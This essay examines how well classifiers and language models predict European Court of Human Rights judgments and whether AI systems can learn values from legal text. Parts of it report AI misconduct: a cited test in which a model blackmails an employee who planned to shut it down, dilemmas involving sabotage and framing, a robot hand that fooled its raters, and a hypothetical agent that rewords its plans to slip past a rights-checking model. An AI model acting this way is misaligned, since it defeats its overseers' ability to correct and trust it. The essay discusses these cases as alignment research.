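| Copy the result of the most similar Grand Chamber case | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| "Violation" if any judge voted for one | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| "No violation" if any judge voted against a violation | 0.04 | 0.14 |
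| Keep only unanimous decisions | 0.01 | 0.15 |

The Grand Chamber test set had only 34 cases, so a model that guessed could easily score between about −0.3 and 0.3. These results can't show which method is best, and the researchers don't claim they do.

For one Chamber case on which the judges were not unanimous, the average prediction was 0.93 when a single vote for a violation was enough to label a training case "violation", and 0.02 when the researchers kept only unanimous decisions. The facts of the case were the same both times, and when the researchers read it they found no clear reason for the difference. Part of the difference may come from the share of violations in the training data, which changes with the labelling rule. The researchers also picked this case as an illustration, so most predictions probably changed less. But a lawyer who received the 0.93 would not know that another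 defensible way of labelling the training cases would have produced a prediction of 0.02.

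## Language models that write out their reasoning

A general language model can predict the outcome of a case without first being trained on thousands of labelled judgments, and it can write a legal assessment before giving its answer. Lawyers can grade the written reasons directly, which is easier than interpreting a list of highlighted words. If the model writes that the ban in the editor's case was disproportionate because the national court refused to look at the contract, a lawyer can check the facts and decide whether that is a good reason.

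But companies train these models on enormous amounts of text, which may include the judgment or news about it, so a model that appears to predict an outcome may be reproducing it from that text. The written reasons may also not be what produced the answer. A model could write sensible reasons for an outcome in its training data even if it could not have worked out that outcome otherwise.

### GPT-5.4 on freedom of expression cases

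Raina and colleagues collected 30 Article 10 cases published since April 2025. For each case, they gave GPT-5.4 the facts and the relevant national law, about 5,000 words on average, and asked for a prediction and an assessment of up to 1,000 words. They also listed the application numbers of the precedents the Court had cited in its own assessment and told the model to cite only those.

They tried three prompts:

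- The plain prompt asked the model to assess the facts by the Court's standards, without describing any steps.
- The expert prompt set out the four steps of the Article 10 test.
- The guide prompt first had the model read the Court's official guide to Article 10 and write its own strategy, which it then applied to the case.

Three senior law students, supervised by an expert, rated 60 assessments of 22 of the cases, with the Court's own assessment alongside. They always compared two assessments of the same case. They recorded whether each of the four steps was present and scored its comprehensiveness from 1 to 5, or 0 if it was missing. They also scored each assessment for conciseness. Three language models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) served as "model judges" and applied the same criteria. The table gives the students' ratings first, then the model judges'.

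| | Plain prompt | Expert prompt | Guide prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps present | 96% / 92% | 100% / 100% | 99% / 99% |
| Comprehensiveness | 3.95 / 3.61 | 4.45 / 4.13 | 4.22 / 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 3.87 / 3.83 | 4.38 / 4.49 | 4.10 / 3.92 |
| Correct predictions | 82% | 77% | 77% |

GPT-5.4 nearly always went through the four steps, even when the prompt didn't mention them. It missed lawfulness most often, but the students still found that step in about 90 percent of the assessments from the plain prompt. Every paragraph number it cited from the facts existed. It cited more than 80 percent of the paragraphs that the Court relied on and the model could see, but it cited about 21 paragraphs per case, while the Court cited about 13.

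The experiment's design partly explains the expert prompt's lead in comprehensiveness, because that prompt required four titled paragraphs, one for each step the students would grade. Missing steps, which counted as 0, account for about a third of the gap in the students' ratings between the plain and expert prompts.

GPT-5.4 did about as well as if it had always answered "violation", which would have been right in 17 of the 22 cases. It was right in 17 with the expert and guide prompts and 18 with the plain one. Raina and colleagues report that any two prompts gave different results on at most one case, so nearly all the errors came from the same five cases. They note a bias towards predicting violations but don't report how often the model answered "no violation". These scores are therefore no evidence that GPT-5.4 could tell the two outcomes apart, but they don't rule it out either, because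 only five of the cases were non-violations. With 17 correct answers out of 22, its true accuracy on similar cases could be anywhere from about 55 to 92 percent.

The expert prompt also contains an error, at least as printed in the paper. Its last step reverses the legal test, telling the model to predict a violation if the restriction *was* necessary and no violation if it was not. In one published example, GPT-5.4 found a restriction unnecessary and correctly answered "violation". Either the researchers used a corrected prompt or the model ignored the instruction and applied the actual law.

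### Does better reasoning go with correct answers?

Raina and colleagues conclude that the quality of the reasoning was almost unrelated to whether the prediction was correct. The average comprehensiveness score was 4.27 for correct predictions and 4.20 for incorrect ones, and the correlation was 0.08.

The small sample weakens this result. The incorrect predictions came from about five cases, so one unusual case could change their average a lot. With 60 assessments, a measured correlation of 0.08 is consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.3. The uncertainty is even greater than that range suggests because many assessments concerned the same cases.

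The students' ratings were also noisy. Their agreement on comprehensiveness was 0.09 on Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as Cohen's kappa. Raina and colleagues say that alpha is low mainly because nearly all the ratings were high, and that the students were within one point of each other 87 percent of the time. But two people choosing between 4 and 5 at random would always be within one point of each other.

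Noise in a rating hides part of any real correlation:

$$\text{observed correlation} \approx \text{true correlation} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

If alpha is a fair measure of how reliable one student's ratings were, the reliability of an average over three students is

$$\frac{3\alpha}{1+2\alpha} = \frac{3 \times 0.09}{1 + 2 \times 0.09} \approx 0.23$$

The square root of 0.23 is about 0.48, so the noise would roughly halve the correlation. An observed correlation of 0.08 would then correspond to a true one of about 0.17, and an observed 0.3 to more than 0.6. By this rough calculation, the experiment could easily have missed a substantial link between good reasoning and correct answers.

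The same problem affects the findings about the model judges. They agreed with each other more than the students did, with an alpha of 0.41 for comprehensiveness, but their scores correlated at only 0.16 to 0.33 with the students' average. Raina and colleagues take this to mean that the judges share their own scoring pattern instead of tracking human judgment. But if the students' average has a reliability of 0.23, even a perfect judge would correlate with it at only about 0.48, and GPT-5.5's 0.33 is fairly good by that standard.

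Some evidence suggests that the model judges overlooked the most important weakness. The students found the most fault with the necessity step, where the Court does its weighing, while the model judges found the most fault with the legitimate-aim step under two of the prompts. Researchers would need ratings from more consistent experts to find out which group was right. Until then, it is sensible not to rely on model judges alone.

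All the raters ranked the prompts in the same order, with the expert prompt first and the plain one last. They also rated the assessments fairly highly, which seems inconsistent with the paper's description of them as "substantively shallow". A close reading of individual cases supports that description better than the ratings do.

### The prison printouts case

In *Tergek v. Türkiye*, a prison withheld internet printouts that a prisoner's sister and wife had sent him. He was serving a sentence for membership of a terrorist organisation, and said the pages contained exercises for an injured ankle and material for a course in real-estate management. He received his sister's pages a year late, after a national judge ruled in his favour, but never received the 61 pages from his wife. The prison withheld those because they were printouts, without considering their content.

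The Chamber found no violation. The judges accepted that the restriction had a basis in law, since the parties didn't dispute this. On necessity, they reasoned that checking large numbers of printouts could overwhelm prison staff, and that printouts could hide messages more easily than published books, which normally go through some review before release. They also noted that prisoners had other ways to get reading material.

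GPT-5.4 answered "violation" with all three prompts. With the expert prompt, it wrote that the authorities' inconsistent reasoning "strongly supports" a finding of unlawfulness, then moved on to the next step. Raina and colleagues object that the Court always reaches a firm conclusion on lawfulness, and that a finding of unlawfulness should have ended the analysis. The answer was vague, but the prompt's instruction was to stop only if the restriction had no basis in national law, and GPT-5.4 had found "some formal basis".

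They also criticise the model for relying on the national judge's ruling about the sister's letter, which they say the Turkish Constitutional Court overturned. The European Court of Human Rights' full judgment, *Case of Tergek v. Türkiye* (2025), shows that the ruling stood. The European Court used it to declare the complaint about that letter inadmissible, because the national judge had already put the matter right. GPT-5.4 made a different mistake by devoting much of its analysis to a complaint that the prisoner had already won before the national judge. It hadn't seen the European Court's discussion of admissibility, but the facts it received stated that he had won and had the letter.

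The two assessments that Raina and colleagues discuss in detail scored only 2 out of 5 on proportionality. Paragraph 23 of the facts given to GPT-5.4 quotes the Constitutional Court's view that inspecting photocopies would place an "unreasonable burden" on prisons and courts. This was the state's best argument, and a lawyer on either side would have had to address it, but none of the three assessments cites the paragraph or mentions the workload. Raina and colleagues suggest that the model lacked the Court's tacit knowledge that a prison needs a workable system, but the facts it was given stated the argument explicitly.

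The model also misused a precedent. All three assessments cite *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* to support the idea that the authorities must examine each case individually. The Court cited it for nearly the opposite point, that a general rule can be more practical than case-by-case decisions. GPT-5.4 had received only the application number and had to rely on its training for the content.

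The model's input omitted the parties' submissions, so it did not show that nobody disputed the lawfulness of the restriction. The model's output criticised the national judge for referring the prisoner to the prison library, but the input also omitted the fact that he had borrowed 69 books from that library.

The wrong prediction alone is a poor reason to mark the model down, because the judges split four to three. The three dissenters had "serious doubts" about lawfulness, since the law mentioned neither printouts nor a power to withhold documents because of their format. They also thought the state had not shown that a blanket ban was necessary, and noted that the ban made no exception for material about health or education. GPT-5.4 took a similar position, but the dissenters also dealt with the Constitutional Court's leading judgment on photocopies, which they thought had addressed the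 issue only briefly.

*Blanket Bans behind Bars* (2025), a legal commentary on Völkerrechtsblog, also argued that the majority had departed from the Court's earlier decisions. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Referral of Tergek v. Türkiye to the Grand Chamber* (2025), a panel accepted the referral on 15 September 2025, so the Chamber's judgment did not become final. The experiment still treats that judgment as the correct answer. A very good assessment could have reached the same conclusion as GPT-5.4, but it would first have had to explain why the burden on prison staff did not justify the ban.

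### Remembered outcomes and hidden reasoning

Raina and colleagues chose recent cases because early experiments had shown that models memorise judgments, especially famous ones. GPT-5.4's training data run to 31 August 2025, so they could still include roughly half of the cases. *Tergek* came out four months before that date, yet the model predicted the opposite of the published result. Memorisation can't explain much success here, because the predictions were barely better than always guessing the same outcome.

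A newer model scoring 95 percent on the same cases would be a bigger concern. GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026 and stronger models have followed, so its results don't show what the best models can do now. Testing those models would require judgments published after their training cutoffs.

Even with entirely new judgments, the experiment would not be forecasting, because the facts come from the final judgment and the list of precedents comes from the Court's reasoning. A well-informed reader who sees *Animal Defenders* on the list can tell that the judges were thinking about general bans. A lawyer advising the prisoner beforehand would not have known this.

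Most of GPT-5.4's reasoning is also hidden. Before writing its visible assessment, the model generates text that OpenAI charges for but doesn't show. The hidden text averaged between about 1,700 and 3,600 tokens, depending on the prompt, compared with about 1,000 to 1,300 for the visible answer. OpenAI can return a short summary of the hidden text, but with the plain prompt, half of the summaries were empty.

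Raina and colleagues compare the hidden text to a court's private deliberations and grade only the visible answer. This is a reasonable way to judge the quality of the stated reasons, since a judge's private thinking can't be read either, but it doesn't show whether those reasons produced the prediction. GPT-5.4 could have chosen "violation" because the Court usually finds one in published Article 10 cases, and then written four suitable paragraphs to justify it.

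### Changing one fact at a time

Steging and colleagues' method of changing one fact at a time can test this. In *Tergek*, GPT-5.4's explanation relied heavily on the prison's failure to examine the pages. The facts could be changed so that staff had read all 61 pages and found a coded message. If the model still answered "violation" and gave a new reason, its original explanation would be much less credible. The model's answer should stay the same if the only change is that the prisoner's brother sent the pages.

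In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. They separately varied a legal feature, whether the lower court had followed precedent, and a non-legal one, how sympathetically the defendant was portrayed. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions but sympathy did not, whereas the human judges had responded to sympathy. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the model showed a similar pattern in an experiment about which jurisdiction's law should apply, while the human judges were inconsistent.

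This is good evidence that even an older language model could respond to a legal rule and not to an irrelevant fact, at least when the materials made the difference clear. Relevant and irrelevant facts are harder to separate under Article 10. The prisoner's injured ankle makes him more sympathetic, but it is also legally relevant because withholding medical information places a heavier burden on him. A model that excluded every fact that might arouse sympathy would get the proportionality test wrong.

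Results in criminal law are less encouraging. *LLMs on Trial*, a 2025 study, changed irrelevant details in real court documents, such as the defendant's sex, and asked models to sentence the defendant in each version, using a separate query each time. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, report that the study found widespread inconsistency and bias.

Chen and colleagues then tested both kinds of change on invented Chinese criminal cases. A model had to list the statutes that applied before and after a change. Some changes mattered legally, such as making an intentional act negligent. Others left the relevant facts alone but added misleading text, such as a reference to a statute that didn't apply. The table shows results for GPT-5.2 alone and for LexGuard, a system that combines GPT-5.2 with a program that checks whether the facts satisfy each statute's conditions.

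| | GPT-5.2 | LexGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changed after a relevant change | 74% | 84% |
| Score for correct statutes after a relevant change (out of 1) | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Answer stayed the same after misleading text | 6% | 26% |

The first row is less impressive because GPT-5.2's answer also changed in 94 percent of the cases with misleading text. The paper's measure counts any change, even to a wrong answer. The second row is therefore better evidence that the model recognised what the new facts meant. The last row is a harsh test, since the researchers designed the text to mislead, and a list of statutes counts as different if a single entry changes. It doesn't measure how often an ordinary irrelevant detail would affect a prediction.

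In *PROSE* (2026), a language model writes such cases by changing a single element of the offence to turn a guilty case into an innocent one. It must keep the people, places and harm the same, and if the defendant repeated the crime, it must change that element on every occasion. The method is meant to help study a bias towards guilty verdicts, which resembles GPT-5.4's bias towards finding violations. Pairs of Article 10 cases written under similar rules would show whether a model answers "no violation" where the law requires it.

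### Predicting damages

When the Court finds a violation, it can order the state to pay the applicant for suffering, humiliation and other harm that has no market price. The Court has no published formula for the amount. For *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (2026), Pu, Gonzalez-Salzberg and colleagues collected 14,575 cases to test whether models could predict these awards. The models received the facts, the violated articles and some background data, but not the applicant's claim or the Court's reasoning about the award. The researchers tested them on 2,897 judgments from December 2021 to March 2026 and used earlier cases for training.

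The table compares GPT-5.4 with a constant guess and with CatBoost, a simpler program that combines many small decision trees and was trained on the earlier awards. The last column shows how well each method ranked the cases from smallest award to largest, where 1 is a perfect order and 0 is no relationship.

| Method | Average error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess the median earlier award | €11,006 | 0 |
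| CatBoost | €9,881 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.4, asked for the amount | €25,438 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4, guided through legal considerations | €16,266 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4, guided and shown five similar earlier cases | €22,051 | 0.25 |

Guiding GPT-5.4 through the considerations a legal expert had identified reduced its average error by more than a third, but the model still did worse than the constant guess. The other general language models also did worse than CatBoost, although one small model narrowly beat the constant guess. The researchers ran most of these tests only once, and a few huge errors can dominate an average. Even so, GPT-5.4 was also much worse than CatBoost at ranking cases by how much they would receive.

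The written reasoning often looked plausible. It covered how serious the harm was, how many people had suffered it and what the Court had done in comparable cases, but the models couldn't turn this into a realistic award. In one case with 195 applicants, the Court awarded €7,500 in total, while Qwen3.5-Plus predicted €1.5 million. Pu and colleagues think the model gave too much weight to the number of applicants, a relevant consideration, by treating the award as a sum of separate payments to each of them.

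Part of the difficulty came from missing information. A third of the test cases had an award of zero, often for procedural reasons that the researchers had removed from the input. They also tested two systems with the applicants' claims and the Court's reasoning about the award, information that again leaked the outcome. The average error fell by about half (from €18,220 to €8,810 for Qwen3.5-Plus), and both systems identified nearly every zero award.

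Most of the benchmark's test judgments were published before GPT-5.4's training cutoff, and each one states the award. If the model could reliably recall a judgment when given its facts, it would have done far better than a constant guess. A model therefore does not necessarily remember a result just because the judgment was in its training data, although it may still remember famous cases.

Pu and colleagues point out that several amounts could be legally defensible on the same facts. If the Court awarded €5,000 and a model predicted €6,000, the benchmark records a €1,000 error even if a different panel of judges could properly have awarded €6,000.

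## What this means for specifying AI values through legal text

The experiments on Strasbourg cases also bear on a proposal in AI safety that AI systems should learn values from the law. Its supporters argue that developers can't foresee every situation a system will meet or say in advance what it should do. *Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2023) describes what can go wrong when developers reward a substitute for what they want. In its example, people watched through a camera and judged a robot hand's attempts to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping.

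Legislators can't foresee every case either, and Nay argues that law has developed ways to cope. A legislature states a general standard, courts apply it to unexpected disputes, and the legislature can amend it if voters dislike the results. The records of this process show how a society applies its values to hard cases, often with explanations.

Instead of legal text, developers could use surveys, pay people to label situations as ethical or unethical, or rely on their own beliefs. Nay objects that none of these has the authority to settle disagreements between the people an AI system affects. Choosing an ethical theory wouldn't help, because philosophers disagree about which one is right and the public has no agreed way to adopt or revise one. Companies also have a commercial reason to want systems that obey the law, since they may be liable for those that break it.

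*Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2022) makes a narrower proposal, that all civilian AI systems should respect negative rights while pursuing their other goals. Negative rights, such as the rights to life and property, protect people from interference. Under this proposal, a behaviour complies if a particular adjudication system, such as a court, would judge that it does. An AI system would predict that judgment before acting and drop any plan that was too risky. Bajgar and Horenovsky list the Strasbourg Court's judgments among the possible sources of training data, and cite the work of Aletras's and Medvedeva's teams as early attempts at such a predictor.

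*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys this kind of research. They stress that democratic law comes from public institutions that have to give reasons, whereas companies write most of the rules for current AI systems. Law also has methods, such as proportionality, for weighing conflicting values. They present legal compliance as a "lower bound" for safe and ethical behaviour, which developers would have to supplement with other methods.

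### Three uses of legal text

A developer could use a judgment such as the one in the editor's case in at least three ways.

| Use | What the model receives | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Training on outcomes | The facts and the label "violation" | Match the label |
| Training on reasoning | The facts and the Court's legal assessment | Learn to produce such assessments |
| Principles as instructions | Article 10 and the four-step test | Apply them to a new case |

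The prediction studies provide evidence mainly about training on outcomes and almost none about training on reasoning, because the classifiers never saw the Court's legal assessment. General language models were probably trained on many full judgments, but the experiments with GPT-5.4 didn't isolate what it learned from them.

The evidence on giving models principles as instructions is limited. The four-step test made GPT-5.4's assessments more comprehensive but did not make its predictions more accurate. The Court's guidance helped the models in Engel and colleagues' small experiment.

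Developers already give models written principles, though most of these principles are not laws. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that the AI company Anthropic intends for its model Claude. According to Kolt and colleagues, an earlier version included principles based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but the current one doesn't. Anthropic also uses the document to produce training data, so training and instruction aren't sharply distinct.

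### From predicting judgments to learning values

The simplest case for training on outcomes has three premises:

1. Judgments express a society's values.
2. A model can learn to predict judgments from the facts.
3. A model that predicts judgments well has learned the values they express.

None of the three papers relies on this argument alone. Nay also wants models to learn from statutes, contracts and lawyers' feedback, and Bajgar and Horenovsky say that case law is not enough on its own. But the argument is tempting because outcomes are the easiest part of a judgment to turn into training data.

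The evidence weakens the third premise most, because it shows that a model can predict well after learning very little of the law. On the 2019 dataset, a system that only recognised inadmissible cases would have beaten the best model. Bench-Capon's networks scored about 99 percent while ignoring two of the conditions for the benefit.

The second premise is better supported, although models did worse on communicated cases and on cases from later years. The drop on later cases also limits an advantage Nay claims for law, that it keeps up with changing values. A trained model does not change when the law does, so developers would have to keep retraining it.

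Bajgar and Horenovsky could reply to the third premise that they need a system that recognises violations, and that if its predictions were right for every plan it might consider, it wouldn't matter whether it had learned the values behind them. This is correct, but no test can cover every plan. They propose general principles because future AI systems will meet situations nobody has foreseen, and a model that relies on a surface cue is most likely to fail where the cue and the legal ground no longer occur together.

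### A reward for matching outcomes

Suppose a company trains a model on 1,000 invented judgments about prisoners injured in custody. The Court found a violation in half of them. The model earns one point whenever its answer matches the Court's.

When the state won, the people who drafted the facts often wrote that the prisoner "failed to" do something, such as report the injury in time. The phrase appears in 400 of the 500 non-violation cases and 50 of the 500 violation cases. A model that predicts "no violation" whenever the phrase appears, and "violation" otherwise, gets 400 + 450 = 850 of the 1,000 cases right.

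A model that tries to infer whether the guards caused the injury might score only 800, because some facts sections omit the medical evidence. Training would then favour relying on the phrase. A real model would probably combine both kinds of information, but training would still encourage it to give the phrase a lot of weight.

A prison now uses an AI agent to manage its clinic, and the company's model checks the agent's plans for violations. The agent could describe one of its plans in two ways:

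- The prisoner failed to return the form by noon, so cancel the appointment for his broken rib.
- The clinic received the prisoner's form ten minutes late, so cancel the appointment for his broken rib.

The prisoner goes without treatment either way, but the model is more likely to approve the first version.

Bajgar and Horenovsky want to discourage risky plans by subtracting a penalty from the agent's reward. They suggest setting it at

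$$\text{penalty} = \frac{R_{\max}}{p}$$

where *R*ₘₐₓ is the most the agent could ever earn from its main task. If a plan has a probability *p* of violating a right, its expected penalty equals that maximum, so the plan can't pay off. With a maximum of 100 points and *p* set at 1 in 1,000, the penalty is 100,000 points.

Suppose cancelling the appointment earns the agent 60 points and has a 5 percent chance of violating the prisoner's rights. The expected penalty is 5,000 points, so the agent should drop the plan. But if the phrase "failed to" leads the model to estimate the risk at 0.01 percent, the expected penalty is only 10 points and the agent goes ahead. A larger penalty would help only if the designers knew how wrong the estimates could be.

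An agent that learns from these scores may also learn to describe all its plans in wording that lowers the penalty. Bajgar and Horenovsky warn against training a system to get around its own safeguards, and recommend making the penalty part of the goal that the agent learns to pursue. That wouldn't solve this problem, because the penalty depends on the faulty model. They acknowledge that preventing AI systems from exploiting such flaws is still an open problem.

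### Knowing a norm and acting on it

Even a model that predicted the Court's decisions perfectly might not act on them. Nay places his proposal in the tradition of Holmes, whose "bad man" cares about the law only to avoid its penalties. Such a person could use an excellent predictor to find harmful acts that no court would punish. Bajgar and Horenovsky mention a similar worry, that governments could use predictions to tailor their conduct or choose the forum most likely to favour them.

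They treat recognising a violation and avoiding it as separate technical problems. An AI system might correctly predict that a plan violates someone's rights and still carry it out, because the reward for its main task outweighs the penalty. Kolt and colleagues similarly distinguish a system's ability to perform legal tasks from its compliance with the law while doing other work, and note that most evaluations measure only the ability. One remedy they consider is for AI systems to adopt something like Hart's internal point of view.

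In a fictional test described in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a model with access to a company's emails learns that an employee who plans to shut the model down is having an affair. One model wrote that using the affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail", called the situation an ethical gray area, and decided to use it. The model had recognised the relevant norm, so teaching it to label such conduct correctly would not have been enough.

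Predicting cases accurately would show at most that a model can identify how the Court applies a norm. Researchers would have to test separately whether the model follows the norm when doing so makes its task harder.

### Better data and newer models

Researchers can fix some of the faults in the prediction studies by adding pairs of cases that differ in one legally relevant fact and by cleaning the data. Namazov and colleagues cleaned their data, and their classifier still performed fairly well.

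Bajgar and Horenovsky concede that the outcome a court is leaning towards often influences how it states the facts. They suggest that an AI system could write the case for both sides. They also propose that human judges rate an AI system's behaviour directly, including behaviour it has only planned. The descriptions would then be written before the decision, which would remove the hindsight problem, although the system's own wording could still mislead the judges. The main difficulty is that expert ratings are expensive and an AI system would need a lot of them.

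Better Strasbourg data would still cover only the conduct of states, but the intended use is to guide AI systems. Bajgar and Horenovsky acknowledge that past cases may not cover the violations that AI systems could commit. A model that applied Article 10 correctly in those cases might still fail to identify what a household robot should do when a guest asks it to delete the owner's security footage.

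Another reply is that newer models already know a lot of legal doctrine. In 2022, Bajgar and Horenovsky asked GPT-3 about a plan to show people conspiracy videos because believers click more predictably. It answered that the plan violated the spirit of the right to freedom of thought, although they did not consider this ability reliable. GPT-5.4 usually followed the Article 10 test without being told to. We can therefore infer little about current models from evidence that a small classifier relied on paragraph numbers.

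This is a good reason not to apply the old results to new systems, but it doesn't restore the third premise. GPT-5.4's predictions were barely better than a constant guess, and its proportionality analysis was sometimes weak. Stronger models may do better at both, but their doctrinal knowledge would still come from general training on text about law, so it would not show that training on outcomes teaches values.

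### Reasons as training targets

The most promising reply is to train models on reasons. Kutasov and colleagues tested a similar idea outside law. They put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime, and it chose the harmful option 22 percent of the time. They then trained copies of the model on different examples.

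| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens) | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the right action and more ethical reasoning | About 30 million | 3% |
| The same method with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

In both sets of similar dilemmas, the assistant avoided the harmful option every time. The responses in the second set more often explained why that option was wrong, and training on them worked much better. Training on 8,000 examples from each set gave a similar result, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

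In the advice examples, a user asked the model what to do when they could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. The model never had to act itself. These examples were much less like the test, but they worked as well as 28 times as much text about dilemmas that resembled it.

Kutasov and colleagues ran a separate automated audit for a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas similar to the test did not improve audit results, even with 85 million tokens, so adding reasons to such cases was apparently not enough. The model trained on advice did best overall. Its training data also covered more varied situations, which may have helped the model apply what it learned more widely.

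In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. Models that remembered the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, which suggests that they had done more than memorise it. But models' answers about what Claude believed differed from their answers about what they themselves believed.

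Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence that examples alone do not determine which values a model learns. They first trained models on documents discussing a written description of how the model should behave, then showed them examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on documents about different descriptions could learn different values from identical examples. Two models could likewise learn to match the same human rights judgments but learn different values from them.

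These findings suggest that a developer who wants a model to learn from the law should train it on the Court's reasoning as well as its outcomes. They also suggest that training on thousands of judgments in the same format might mainly improve the model's behaviour in similar cases. The legal equivalent of the advice data would be text in which a lawyer explains to a prison governor, a newspaper owner or a software company why a planned measure would violate someone's rights, and suggests what to do instead.

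But the results may not carry over to law. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude revise each piece of advice to fit the constitution. Without this step, the rate of harmful choices was 19 percent, so the quality of the responses mattered a great deal. Court judgments are less uniform than these revised responses. Several judges agree on a text that justifies their decision, sometimes with dissents attached. A model trained on such texts could learn to write persuasive reasons for whichever side it had already chosen.

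The tests also involved acts that almost everyone condemns. It is much harder to say what a model should learn from a case that split the judges four to three. The researchers worked at Anthropic and mostly tested its smaller models, and they acknowledge they don't fully understand why some of the methods work.

Researchers could settle part of this by training one copy of a model on the facts and outcomes of cases, a second on the same cases with the Court's reasoning, and a third on legal advice about similar problems. They could then compare the copies on pairs of cases that differ in one fact, and on ordinary office tasks in which violating someone's rights would save time. The office tasks matter more for the proposal because they measure what the models do.

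### Contested, unjust and silent law

All of this assumes the first premise, that judgments express values an AI system should have. Bajgar and Horenovsky's definition barely allows for a court being wrong. If the Court wrongly ruled against the editor, the ban on the newspaper would count as respecting human rights until a later decision changed the law. They want their adjudication system to be able to overrule itself, but an AI system would have to act before the mistake was corrected.

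Judges can find "no violation" without approving of what the state did, because the finding may mean only that the measure was within legal limits. A model that learned values from such labels could wrongly treat a permitted measure as one the state should take.

Even simple rules leave room for disagreement. Nay describes an experiment in which 52 programmers each wrote code to enforce speed limits. Given the same driving data, their programs issued very different numbers of speeding tickets. Kolt and colleagues reply that ambiguity affects any instructions in ordinary language, including those companies write for AI systems, and that courts at least have established methods for dealing with it.

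Unjust laws are a harder problem. Kolt and colleagues say that an AI system should clearly refuse to follow laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. But a system that chooses which laws to obey could undermine the equal application of the law. They mention international human rights as a possible standard for judging national laws. Using that standard would give courts such as the European Court of Human Rights more influence over AI systems, so it would matter even more whether models had learned the Court's reasons or its drafting habits.

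Some laws are reasonable in general but harmful if an AI system applies them without exception. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that obeys the speed limit even in a medical emergency.

The law often gives no guidance on how an AI system should act. No human rights court is likely to decide, for example, whether a tutoring program should give a struggling pupil the answer or another hint. Nay accepts that AI systems will need ethical guidance where no law applies or the law is prejudiced, and that public law mostly consists of prohibitions. Bajgar and Horenovsky avoid part of this difficulty by using law only to limit what AI systems may do to people, and leaving the systems' positive goals to other methods.
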